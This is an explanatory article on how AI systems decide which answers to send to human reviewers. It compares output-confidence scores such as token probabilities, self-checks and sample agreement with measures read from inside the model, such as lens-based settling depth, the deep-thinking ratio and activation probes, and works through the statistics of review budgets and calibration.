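# Internal computation signals and output confidence for deciding when an AI should defer to a human

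## How a decision is routed to a human, and which signals can trigger it

Deferral means handing a decision to a human instead of acting on an AI model's answer. The system still runs its model on every case, scores each answer, and sends the cases with the worst scores to a person. The other answers are used without human review. For example, the medical screening system in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) keeps the classifications in which its model is most confident and defers the rest.

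The idea, known as "selective prediction" or the "reject option", is much older than today's AI systems. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv described it as about sixty years old. One early result, Chow's rule, sets the threshold for rejecting a case based on the penalties for rejecting and for being wrong. Researchers have not settled which score to compare with the threshold. Most systems use the model's confidence in its output, but researchers have also proposed scores based on the numbers the model computes internally on the way to an answer. People can check only some of the cases, so a poor score wastes their time on answers that were already right and lets mistakes through.

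### Coverage and risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The function f gives an answer for every input. The function g returns 1 if the system should act on that answer and 0 if it should not, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases for which g returns 1. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

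Suppose a model decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 wrong. The insurer sends the 200 least confident decisions to its staff, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. Coverage is then 80%, and the selective risk is 40 errors in the remaining 800 decisions, or 5%, down from 10%. If the insurer had picked the 200 claims at random, the risk would have stayed at about 10%.

Moving the threshold changes both risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. With a good score, risk drops quickly as coverage falls. To summarise the curve in one number, researchers sort the cases from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on up to the full set, and average the results. A lower average is better. An error near the top of the list counts in almost all of those error rates, so confident errors (wrong answers with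 a high confidence score) raise the average most.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, show how much coverage a network gives up to reduce its errors. Their network classified about 93.5% of images correctly. Its error rate was 4.9% at 96% coverage, 2.6% at 90% coverage, and 0.9% at 79% coverage. The first 2.3-point drop in error therefore required giving up about six points of coverage, while the next 1.7-point drop required giving up eleven.

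Geifman and El-Yaniv used held-out labelled images to set each threshold so that the true error rate would stay under a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. This type of guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that when the mix of question groups shifted after the threshold was set, the error rate under a single overall threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials.

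### The review budget

A threshold sets how suspect an answer must be before it goes to a person, so the number of referrals varies from day to day. Most organisations, however, have a fixed number of reviewers, who can check a fixed number of cases. The share of decisions they have time to check is the review budget. Gulati and Wunder (2026) study review under a fixed budget in *Auditing the Judge*. In their set-up, a model solves each problem and a score ranks the answers. The operator sends reviewers as many of the lowest-scoring answers as the budget allows, and the rest go out unreviewed.

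Two measures describe the outcome. Error recall is the fraction of all wrong answers that land in the review pile. Residual risk is the error rate among the answers that nobody reviewed. If p is the model's overall error rate and b the review budget, then

residual risk = p × (1 − recall) / (1 − b)

so at a given budget and error rate, either measure determines the other. A study that reports improvements in both has found one improvement.

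In one of Gulati and Wunder's experiments, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open language model from Alibaba, answered 1,319 school mathematics problems and got about 107 wrong. The model then judged its own answers, and Gulati and Wunder compared two scores from that step: the probability the model gave to the word "yes" when asked if the answer was correct, and the output of a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. Human review was limited to 5% of the answers, or about 66. The yes-probability selected about 33 of the errors for review and the classifier about 43, leaving error rates of 5.9% and 5.1% among the unreviewed answers. Even a perfectly accurate score would have selected only 66 of the 107 errors, because there were more errors than reviews.

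Studies more commonly report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a review budget, which makes it convenient for comparing studies, but it can mislead. In the experiment just described, the yes-probability had an AUROC of 0.873 and the classifier 0.858. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and it favors the yes-probability, even though the classifier did better at 5% review.

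Gulati and Wunder prove why this can happen. Average the error recall over every possible budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, and the result is

average recall = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC

AUROC gives performance around an 80% review budget as much weight as performance around a 5% budget, although few people who could review 80% of the answers would have much need for a score. Two scores with the same AUROC can have quite different errors at the very top of the list, and reviewers with a small budget see only that part.

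### Calibration and ranking

Much of the research on confidence concerns calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. But a well-calibrated score is not necessarily a good guide to which answers need checking.

A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But the score gives reviewers no reason to check one answer before another. If they have time to check 50 of 1,000 answers, using the score is no better than choosing at random, and they will find about ten of the 200 errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and carry no information about which predictions are right.

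Conversely, a poorly calibrated model can still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one. Its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, but every right answer still ranks above every wrong one. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing which answers to keep. When a fixed number of cases can go to human review, only the order of the scores matters, so halving or squaring every score sends the same cases to reviewers.

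Calibration is useful when the operator reasons in probabilities. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, an operator who releases only answers above 80% confidence keeps the error rate of released answers below 20%, without tuning the threshold. Calibrated scores also let the operator weigh the expected cost of a mistake against the cost of a reviewer's time.

A model that makes the yes-or-no choice to defer by itself can also learn how often to defer without reliably identifying which problems to defer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it, in this case to a stronger AI system. One version of the model Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. However, only 79.0% of its individual decisions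 were correct, slightly worse than if it had never delegated.

### Layers, activations and lenses

Understanding scores that come from inside a model requires some knowledge of how the model works. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. The intermediate numbers are called hidden activations.

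Each layer in a transformer reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original representation and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an output layer turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

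Because every layer writes to the same stream, one can apply the output layer to the stream partway through the model and see which token it would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This method is called the logit lens. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these early predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one, but the method works badly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for two of them, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. One possible cause is that middle layers encode information differently from the last layer, for which the output layer was built.

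Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer. The correction is a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted so that sending the corrected stream through the output layer gives a distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. The corrected predictions match the final output much better than the uncorrected ones. However, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the objection that, because of this training target, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer when a prompt requires intermediate steps that never appear in the text, and so misses those steps. This matters for any claim about when a model reached its answer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which Belrose and colleagues also tested, the logit lens showed no sensible predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens showed them earlier for the same text and the same computation.

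### The candidate signals

Output confidence is any certainty score taken from what the model outputs. It may be the probability of the tokens in the answer, or the model's judgement when the operator asks if its answer is correct. It may also be agreement among repeated answers. If the model answers the same question five times and gives the same result each time, the score is high. Semantic entropy refines this method by first grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. These scores work without access to the model's internals, although some need the provider to release token probabilities, and repeated answers multiply the running cost. Their weak point is that a confident error gets a high score, which puts it at the back of the review queue.

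A computation measure scores how much processing an answer took. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the model's top prediction stays the same as its final answer. Settling depth is the first layer whose full predicted distribution comes within a set distance of the final layer's. For long answers, the deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens that settle only in the last layers. These measures don't require examples of right and wrong answers, but they do require the model's activations and usually a lens to read them with. An answer might settle late because the problem is too hard for the model, or because later layers corrected a bad first guess. The first reading is a reason to send late-settling answers to the reviewer, while the second is a reason to send early-settling ones. Belrose and colleagues found that examples which take many training steps to learn also tend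 to settle in later layers. This suggests that depth tracks difficulty, but a model can still answer a difficult question correctly.

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden activations, here to predict whether an answer is wrong. Gulati and Wunder's experiment used one to read Qwen2.5's activations. Probes are appealing because the yes-probability is a single number derived from the many thousands the model computes while judging an answer, and some of the lost information may bear on whether the answer is correct. Training a probe requires labelled data, so someone must first collect the model's answers and mark them right or wrong. The probe may also learn surface features common in wrong answers, such as their length, and nothing about the reasoning in them.

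### Errors caught and errors prevented

The results so far measure how many wrong answers reach a reviewer, but organisations want fewer wrong decisions, and catching more errors doesn't always achieve that. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. With a budget of 144 reviews, they compared a queue that ranked answers by risk alone with one that also considered how serious each error was and how easily a reviewer could correct it. Both queues caught nearly the same number of errors, but only about 43 of those in the risk-only queue could be corrected from the evidence supplied, compared with about 102 in the other. The experiment used a fixed rule to decide which errors were correctable, so it doesn't show how human reviewers would have done.

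Many studies assume that the human reviewer is always right. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025), which tests several scores for choosing the cases a person should correct, makes this assumption, so it treats every error caught as an error prevented. Real reviewers miss some errors and sometimes overturn correct answers. The number of errors prevented is therefore the number of wrong answers they correct minus the number of correct answers they make wrong. An approach called learning to defer accounts for this by including the human's own error rate in the routing rule.

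The comparison between signals should therefore keep the model's answers, the reviewers and the amount of reviewing the same, and change only the score used to choose which cases people review. The goal is to find which signal prevents the most errors.

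## The case for output confidence

The best argument for using output confidence comes from decision theory. If a score equals the probability that the model's answer is right, given everything the operator can observe, then no other signal can improve the choice of which cases to defer. Real confidence scores only estimate that probability, so their defenders need to show that the estimates are good, or at least that they rank the cases nearly correctly.

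### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, from 1970, comes from comparing two costs. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs c, and reviewers always find the right answer. Let m be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Acting on that answer has an expected cost of 1 − m, the chance of an error. Deferring costs c, whatever the model answered. Deferring is cheaper when 1 − m is greater than c, so the rule is

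defer when m < 1 − c

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.05, so the system should act on it. An answer with a 70% chance has an expected cost of 0.3, three times the cost of a review, so it should go to a person. With 500 cases of each kind, acting on everything costs 175 on average and reviewing everything costs 100. Following Chow's rule costs 75 on average, with 25 from errors and 50 from reviews.

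The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise defers, so it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An operator with a fixed review budget needs only the ranking by m.

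Chow's rule is the special case in which the second decision-maker is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. If reviewers instead get 5% of every kind of case wrong, the expected loss from deferring is c + 0.05, and the threshold in the example drops from 0.9 to 0.85. The ranking of cases stays the same, and can change only if reviewers are more accurate on some kinds of case than others.

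### When no further information helps

*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) states exactly when confidence is enough to decide whether a small language model should pass a query to a larger one. The paper calls a score sufficient if any two cases with the same score have the same expected gain from deferring, whatever else the operator knows about them. The best rule defers whenever that gain is positive, so if the score is sufficient, the rule needs only the score and extra information cannot improve it. For the rule to be a simple threshold, the gain must also fall as confidence rises.

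With human reviewers, this requires strong assumptions. Error costs, review costs and reviewer accuracy must be the same for all cases with the same score. The score must also contain everything the operator could learn about whether the answer is right, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose the model reports 82.5% confidence, the average of 95% and 70%, in all 1,000 cases above. The score is perfectly calibrated, but Chow's rule would now send every case to review, at a cost of 100 instead of 75. Any signal that separated the two groups, including one read from the activations, would save the difference.

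Charalampakos and colleagues tested whether the small model's confidence was enough to predict which of the two language models would do better on a query. They trained one predictor on confidence alone and another on confidence plus extra information, such as a numerical representation of the query text. The differences between the predictors were not statistically significant, so the researchers used confidence alone. But their test compared each result with only ten random reshuffles of the data. By the formula they give, the p-value could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so no improvement could have reached the usual 0.05 level. Some improvements were large, so confidence alone was probably not enough for at least some tasks. For example, adding the query text cut the squared prediction error from 0.204 to 0.125 on a set of news articles to sort by topic, though it made predictions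 slightly worse on question answering and translation.

### How to compute the scores

The score that takes the least compute uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice, systems add the logarithms, which ranks answers the same way. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59. Long answers get low scores just for being long, so many systems average the log-probabilities instead, which in this example is equivalent to a probability of 0.9 per token.

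In a long chain of reasoning, averaging confidence over thousands of tokens can hide one bad step. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, score each token by the negative average log-probability of the k most likely candidates. The score is high when one candidate takes nearly all the probability. They then average the scores over the last 2,048 tokens, or over the least confident stretches of the reasoning. The model already computes these probabilities, so the method adds almost no computation, but the provider has to release the probabilities.

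A second score, P(True), comes from a self-check like the one that produced the yes-probability in Gulati and Wunder's experiment. The operator asks the model whether its answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. This requires one more short call to the model and access to token probabilities.

Stated confidence is simpler still. The operator asks the model to write a number from 0 to 100 next to its answer. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model that produces text.

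Agreement can also be measured from text alone, as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Sampling can take a lot of computation when the samples are also used to improve the answer. Fu and colleagues report that majority voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 68% to 82%, but required 511 extra solutions per question and 100 million extra tokens.

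### Self-checks against token probabilities

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether a self-check is worth a second call, using five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Each model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question by average log-probability, then judged whether that answer was true.

The self-check worked best for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions. Average log-probability ranked the model's answers little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.555, while the self-check reached 0.886. The model got 39.8% of all questions wrong. At 80% coverage, the error rate fell to 36.9% with average log-probability and to 27.1% with the self-check. Out of 1,000 questions, deferring 200 would therefore catch about 103 errors with average log-probability and about 181 with the self-check. Even a perfect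 ranking would leave an error rate of 24.8%, because 198 errors would remain among the 800 answers.

Phalod also tested summed log-probability, which needs no second call, and its error rate at 80% coverage was even lower, at 23.5%. This is below the limit for a perfect ranking because the sum and the average choose different answers, and the sum's answers were more often right. When used to rank the answers it had chosen, the sum did worse than the self-check, with an AUROC of 0.753. So the self-check was better at finding errors, but an operator could have reduced the error rate more at this coverage by changing how answers were chosen.

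Results were weaker on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The self-check reduced Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while summed log-probability reduced it to 37.5%. For a smaller Qwen model, the self-check's AUROC was 0.620 with one prompt wording and 0.548 with another. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it was 0.363, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may fail to detect falsehoods in fluent answers, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, self-checks are least useful for errors that come from false beliefs in the training data, since the same beliefs affect the check.

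### Access and labels

Output confidence also has a large practical advantage. Customers who use a commercial model through an API (an interface for sending it requests over the internet) usually cannot read its activations, but they can still get its stated confidence and measure how often its answers agree.

An operator can use output confidence to rank cases from a new task without any labelled examples, and send the lowest-ranked ones to reviewers from the first day. A probe has to be trained first. The operator still needs some labels to measure how well the ranking works. A fixed threshold such as Chow's also needs labels, unless there is already good reason to trust the model's calibration.

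### Calibration of current models

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. A model can also improve its Brier score by knowing more answers, so the score doesn't measure calibration alone.

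Newer models also differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, becoming mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. In that harder condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 60%. All but five were in the 90–100% band, which contained about 22 of the 26 errors. The other five were good candidates for review, since four were wrong, but most of the errors had nearly the same stated confidence as the right answers.

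A model's stated probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still rank problems usefully, even when the problems are very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to solve them. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Someone who took the probabilities literally and relied on the model whenever it gave 70% or more would have relied on it for 26 problems, of which it solved six. Still, the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. The model also made these forecasts before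 working on the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Part of the overconfidence may come from training. Reasoning models often learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model then loses no reward by guessing wildly instead of admitting doubt, and it gets the same reward whether it states 55% confidence or 99%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that a model trained this way is likely to be overconfident.

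A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. Under such a rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

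*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, a method that adds a proper scoring rule to the usual reward for being right. It subtracts a Brier penalty from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model reports its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence would avoid the Brier penalty but earn no reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a general proof that some scoring rules reward accuracy and calibration together.

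Other methods change where the confidence comes from. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the tokens a model uses to state its confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

The Brier score rewards good ranking as well as calibration. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, reporting 82.5% for every case gives an average penalty of 0.144, while reporting 95% for one group and 70% for the other gives 0.129. Training therefore pushes the model to tell the groups apart, if it has the information to do so.

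### Errors that reasoning makes consistent

The main objection to output confidence concerns models that reason in writing before they answer. Agreement between sampled answers catches errors only when the model's wrong answers differ. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all eight samples, that answer gets a perfect score.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes this more common. The study used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with reasoning switched on or off using the same weights. This avoids the differences in training and size that usually make reasoning models hard to compare with other models. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

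The main measure was the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives six wrong answers, four "12" and two "15", then 7 of the 15 possible pairs match and the probability is 0.47. Switching reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.133. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487.

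Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from harder problems. Althoubi checked this by keeping only the problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, although many of the individual differences are too uncertain to support a conclusion on their own, and the study tested only two models.

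Althoubi fitted a formula to predict which answers were right from six signals, including agreement, the length of the reasoning and the log-probability of the answer tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, higher confidence in the answer tokens therefore counted as evidence of an error, possibly because the model settles on its answer during the reasoning and the tokens' probability shows only how firmly it has settled.

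An operator who assumed that a high log-probability was always a good sign could therefore send the wrong cases to review. Finding out whether a high score indicates a correct answer or an error requires labelled answers, which removes some of the score's practical advantage.

A defender can reply that the log-probability result is narrow. The weight describes what log-probability adds once the other five signals are known, so it doesn't show that log-probability alone ranks answers backwards. It also comes from a single fit, without a margin of error. In the larger model, the weight was negative in both modes, so there was no reversal.

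Other evidence suggests that token probabilities remain useful in some reasoning models. Fu and colleagues kept only the most confident 10% of 512 solutions to each problem. On one set of competition mathematics problems, this raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%, but slightly lowered Qwen3-32B's, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Althoubi weighted votes by confidence without discarding the least confident answers, and none of the 280 combinations of methods, models and benchmarks clearly beat a plain majority vote. Both experiments compared solutions to the same problem, whereas deciding when to defer requires comparing answers to different problems.

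Agreement also remains a good signal when reasoning is on, although errors become harder to find. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger. On the other four benchmarks combined, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger. Reasoning also left far fewer errors to find, as the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right dropped from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the ten comparisons.

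Some low AUROCs on multiple-choice tests reflect lucky guesses by the model. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model without reasoning training, answered 38.6% of questions correctly on a four-option science test. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about half of its right answers were lucky. No signal could tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so Althoubi calculates that the AUROC of agreement could not exceed 0.735, compared with the observed 0.605. The same limit would apply to a probe, because the activations contain no information about whether a truly random guess is right.

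These replies don't help with wrong answers that the model gives every time, since agreement alone cannot distinguish them from consistently right ones. Training may help. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that measured how concentrated a model's errors were and used the result to train its stated confidence. Across six benchmarks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 25.4 to 6.4 percentage points, and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. An AUROC of 0.673 is still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking, and the study's two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, were not reasoning models.

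## The case for measuring how much computation an answer took

Output confidence describes only the end of a model's computation. A 40-layer model might answer two questions with 95% probability each, where the first answer has been its top prediction since layer 10 and the second only since layer 38. A measure of computation would distinguish these answers even though their output confidence is the same. This might help find errors that confidence misses, such as a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample.

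### Prediction depth in image networks

An early version of the idea comes from image classification. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how early a network settled on its classification of each image. They ran the training images through the network and stored the activations at selected layers. To get a layer's classification of an image, they found the 30 training images with the most similar activations at that layer and took the most common label among them.

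Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which these classifications all match the network's final answer. If the final answer is "cat" and the layers give dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, the prediction depth is the fourth layer, because the agreement at the second layer didn't last.

The depths are mostly what one would expect. In the examples Baldock and colleagues show, typical images have a depth of zero, meaning that comparing raw pixels was enough to give the final answer. The images that got their final answer only at the last layer are confusing or mislabeled. Average depth was lowest on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and highest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Different networks also tended to need many layers for the same images, so depth is partly a property of the image.

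To test whether depth also tracks errors, the researchers trained 250 copies of a network on each set of images. Each copy learned from a random 90% of the images and classified the other 10%. Classifications with a low prediction depth were right more often. Nearly all the copies also gave an image the same class at low depths, while at high depths the class often depended on the random seed and the choice of training images. In a separate test, the depth in one network predicted how well 24 other networks would agree about an image. This is useful because training 24 extra networks to measure uncertainty takes a lot of computation.

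However, for some images with a low depth, most copies agreed on the same wrong class. Reviewers who started with the deepest answers would reach these errors last, just as reviewers who started with the least confident answers would reach confident errors last. Baldock and colleagues also found that images with a low depth had a larger output margin between the chosen class and its rivals, so depth and output confidence carry some of the same information.

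### The deep-thinking ratio

A language model may write thousands of tokens before answering, so a measure of computation has to combine the depths of many tokens into one score. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with the deep-thinking ratio.

They first use the logit lens to get a probability distribution over the next token at every layer. They then measure how far each layer's distribution q is from the final distribution p, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

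JSD = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy, which is higher when the probability spreads over more tokens. The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. The token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less.

The last step is to calculate the deep-thinking ratio, which is the fraction of the response's tokens that settle in the late layers. The first late layer is 0.85 times the total number of layers, rounded up. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, the late layers are 31 to 36.

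For example, in a 10-layer model with a depth fraction of 0.8, the late part begins at layer 8. If five tokens settle at layers 3, 4, 9, 8 and 5, two of them settle late and the ratio is 0.4. With a fraction of 0.85, the late part would begin at layer 9 and the ratio would be 0.2.

A threshold of 0.5 is fairly loose. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the final layer gives "13" a probability of 90%. A middle layer that gives "13" only 20% has a divergence of about 0.40, so the token counts as settled even though that layer favors the other token. Conversely, if a layer gives "13" just 2% and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens, its top prediction already matches the final one, but the divergence is about 0.93, so the token doesn't count as settled. Settling depth can therefore come before or after prediction depth. Unlike prediction depth, it doesn't require the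 agreement to last.

Chen and colleagues plotted the divergences for one GPT-OSS-120B answer to a science question. Words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while the tokens after "+" and "=" and the answer itself settled late. This fits the idea that tokens settle late when the model has something to work out. When the answer "13" reappeared, it settled in an earlier layer, perhaps because the model could now copy it.

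The ratio measures the share of tokens whose predictions kept changing until late layers, not the number of operations the model performed. A standard transformer runs every token through every layer, so a token that settles at layer 3 takes about as much computation as one that settles at layer 35. Because the ratio is a share, a long response can have a lower ratio than a short one but more late-settling tokens. Chen and colleagues give two responses to the same geometry problem. The correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong response therefore contained about 3,850 late-settling tokens, more than five times as many as the correct one, which had about 710.

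### The correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning levels each, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics problems and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. They sorted the responses into five equal groups by the ratio, computed each group's accuracy, and measured how accuracy correlated with the ratio.

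Responses with a higher deep-thinking ratio were more often right, with a correlation that averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and question set and was negative in only two. The best confidence score, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from all being equal, averaged 0.605. Ranking the responses from longest to shortest gave 0.594, and the average log-probability of the tokens gave 0.527.

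These correlations are weak evidence of how well the ratio would find errors. If the five groups had accuracies of 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%, the correlation would be 1 because accuracy rises in equal steps. But if the ratio didn't separate right from wrong answers within each group, its AUROC would be 0.52, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues don't report AUROC.

A correlation calculated from five points is also imprecise. As a rough guide, it has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The deep-thinking ratio's correlation does so in 12 of the 32 combinations.

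The ratio did better than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 combinations, but two combinations also account for nearly all of its average lead. Self-certainty had strongly negative correlations for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond and for GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning on one of the mathematics sets. Without these two, the average lead falls from 0.082 to about 0.001. Avoiding negative correlations is valuable because a score that ranks answers backwards is worse than no score, but the ratio had them only slightly less often, in two combinations compared with three for self-certainty. On GPQA-Diamond, another simple confidence score, the negative entropy of the token probabilities, had a higher correlation than the ratio for four of the eight variants.

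The result also depends on how distance between layers is measured. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning, the Jensen–Shannon version had a correlation of 0.869 on one mathematics set. Replacing it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a closely related measure, gave −0.698, so an operator who used that version would have ranked the answers backwards. Chen and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the Kullback–Leibler version is unstable because early layers spread their probability over many tokens.

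### Choosing among answers to one question

Chen and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio as a practical way to choose among a model's own answers. They sampled 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took a majority vote among those. To save computation, they calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens and stopped generating the rejected responses at that point.

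With GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning, choosing by the ratio raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, to 94.7%, from 92.7% for a vote among all 48 answers. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is a little over half a problem. The 49% drop in generated tokens is more impressive. Choosing by self-certainty reduced tokens about as much, but its accuracy was 87.3%. On GPQA-Diamond, self-certainty did better, with 76.0% against 74.7% for the ratio.

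The ratio from the first 50 tokens worked as well as the ratio from the whole response, which gave 94.0%. After 50 tokens, a model answering a competition problem has usually only begun to restate it. The ratio may therefore reflect how a response begins, such as whether the model starts with a promising approach, more than how much computation the answer took.

Choosing among answers to one question is also easier than deciding which answers to defer. Suppose algebra answers all have ratios near 0.15 and geometry answers all have ratios near 0.25, with right answers slightly higher than wrong ones in each subject. The ratio would identify the better answers to any one question. But a review queue sorted from lowest ratio to highest would put all the algebra ahead of all the geometry, regardless of which answers were wrong.

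### Differences between models and settings

GPT-OSS-120B has the same weights at every reasoning level, and only an instruction in the prompt changes. Chen and colleagues found that at higher levels the model was more accurate but had a lower deep-thinking ratio. They suggest that it spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the late layers. If an operator mixed answers from all the levels and treated low ratios as suspect, too many of the answers sent for review would come from the most accurate level. Chen and colleagues caution that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes.

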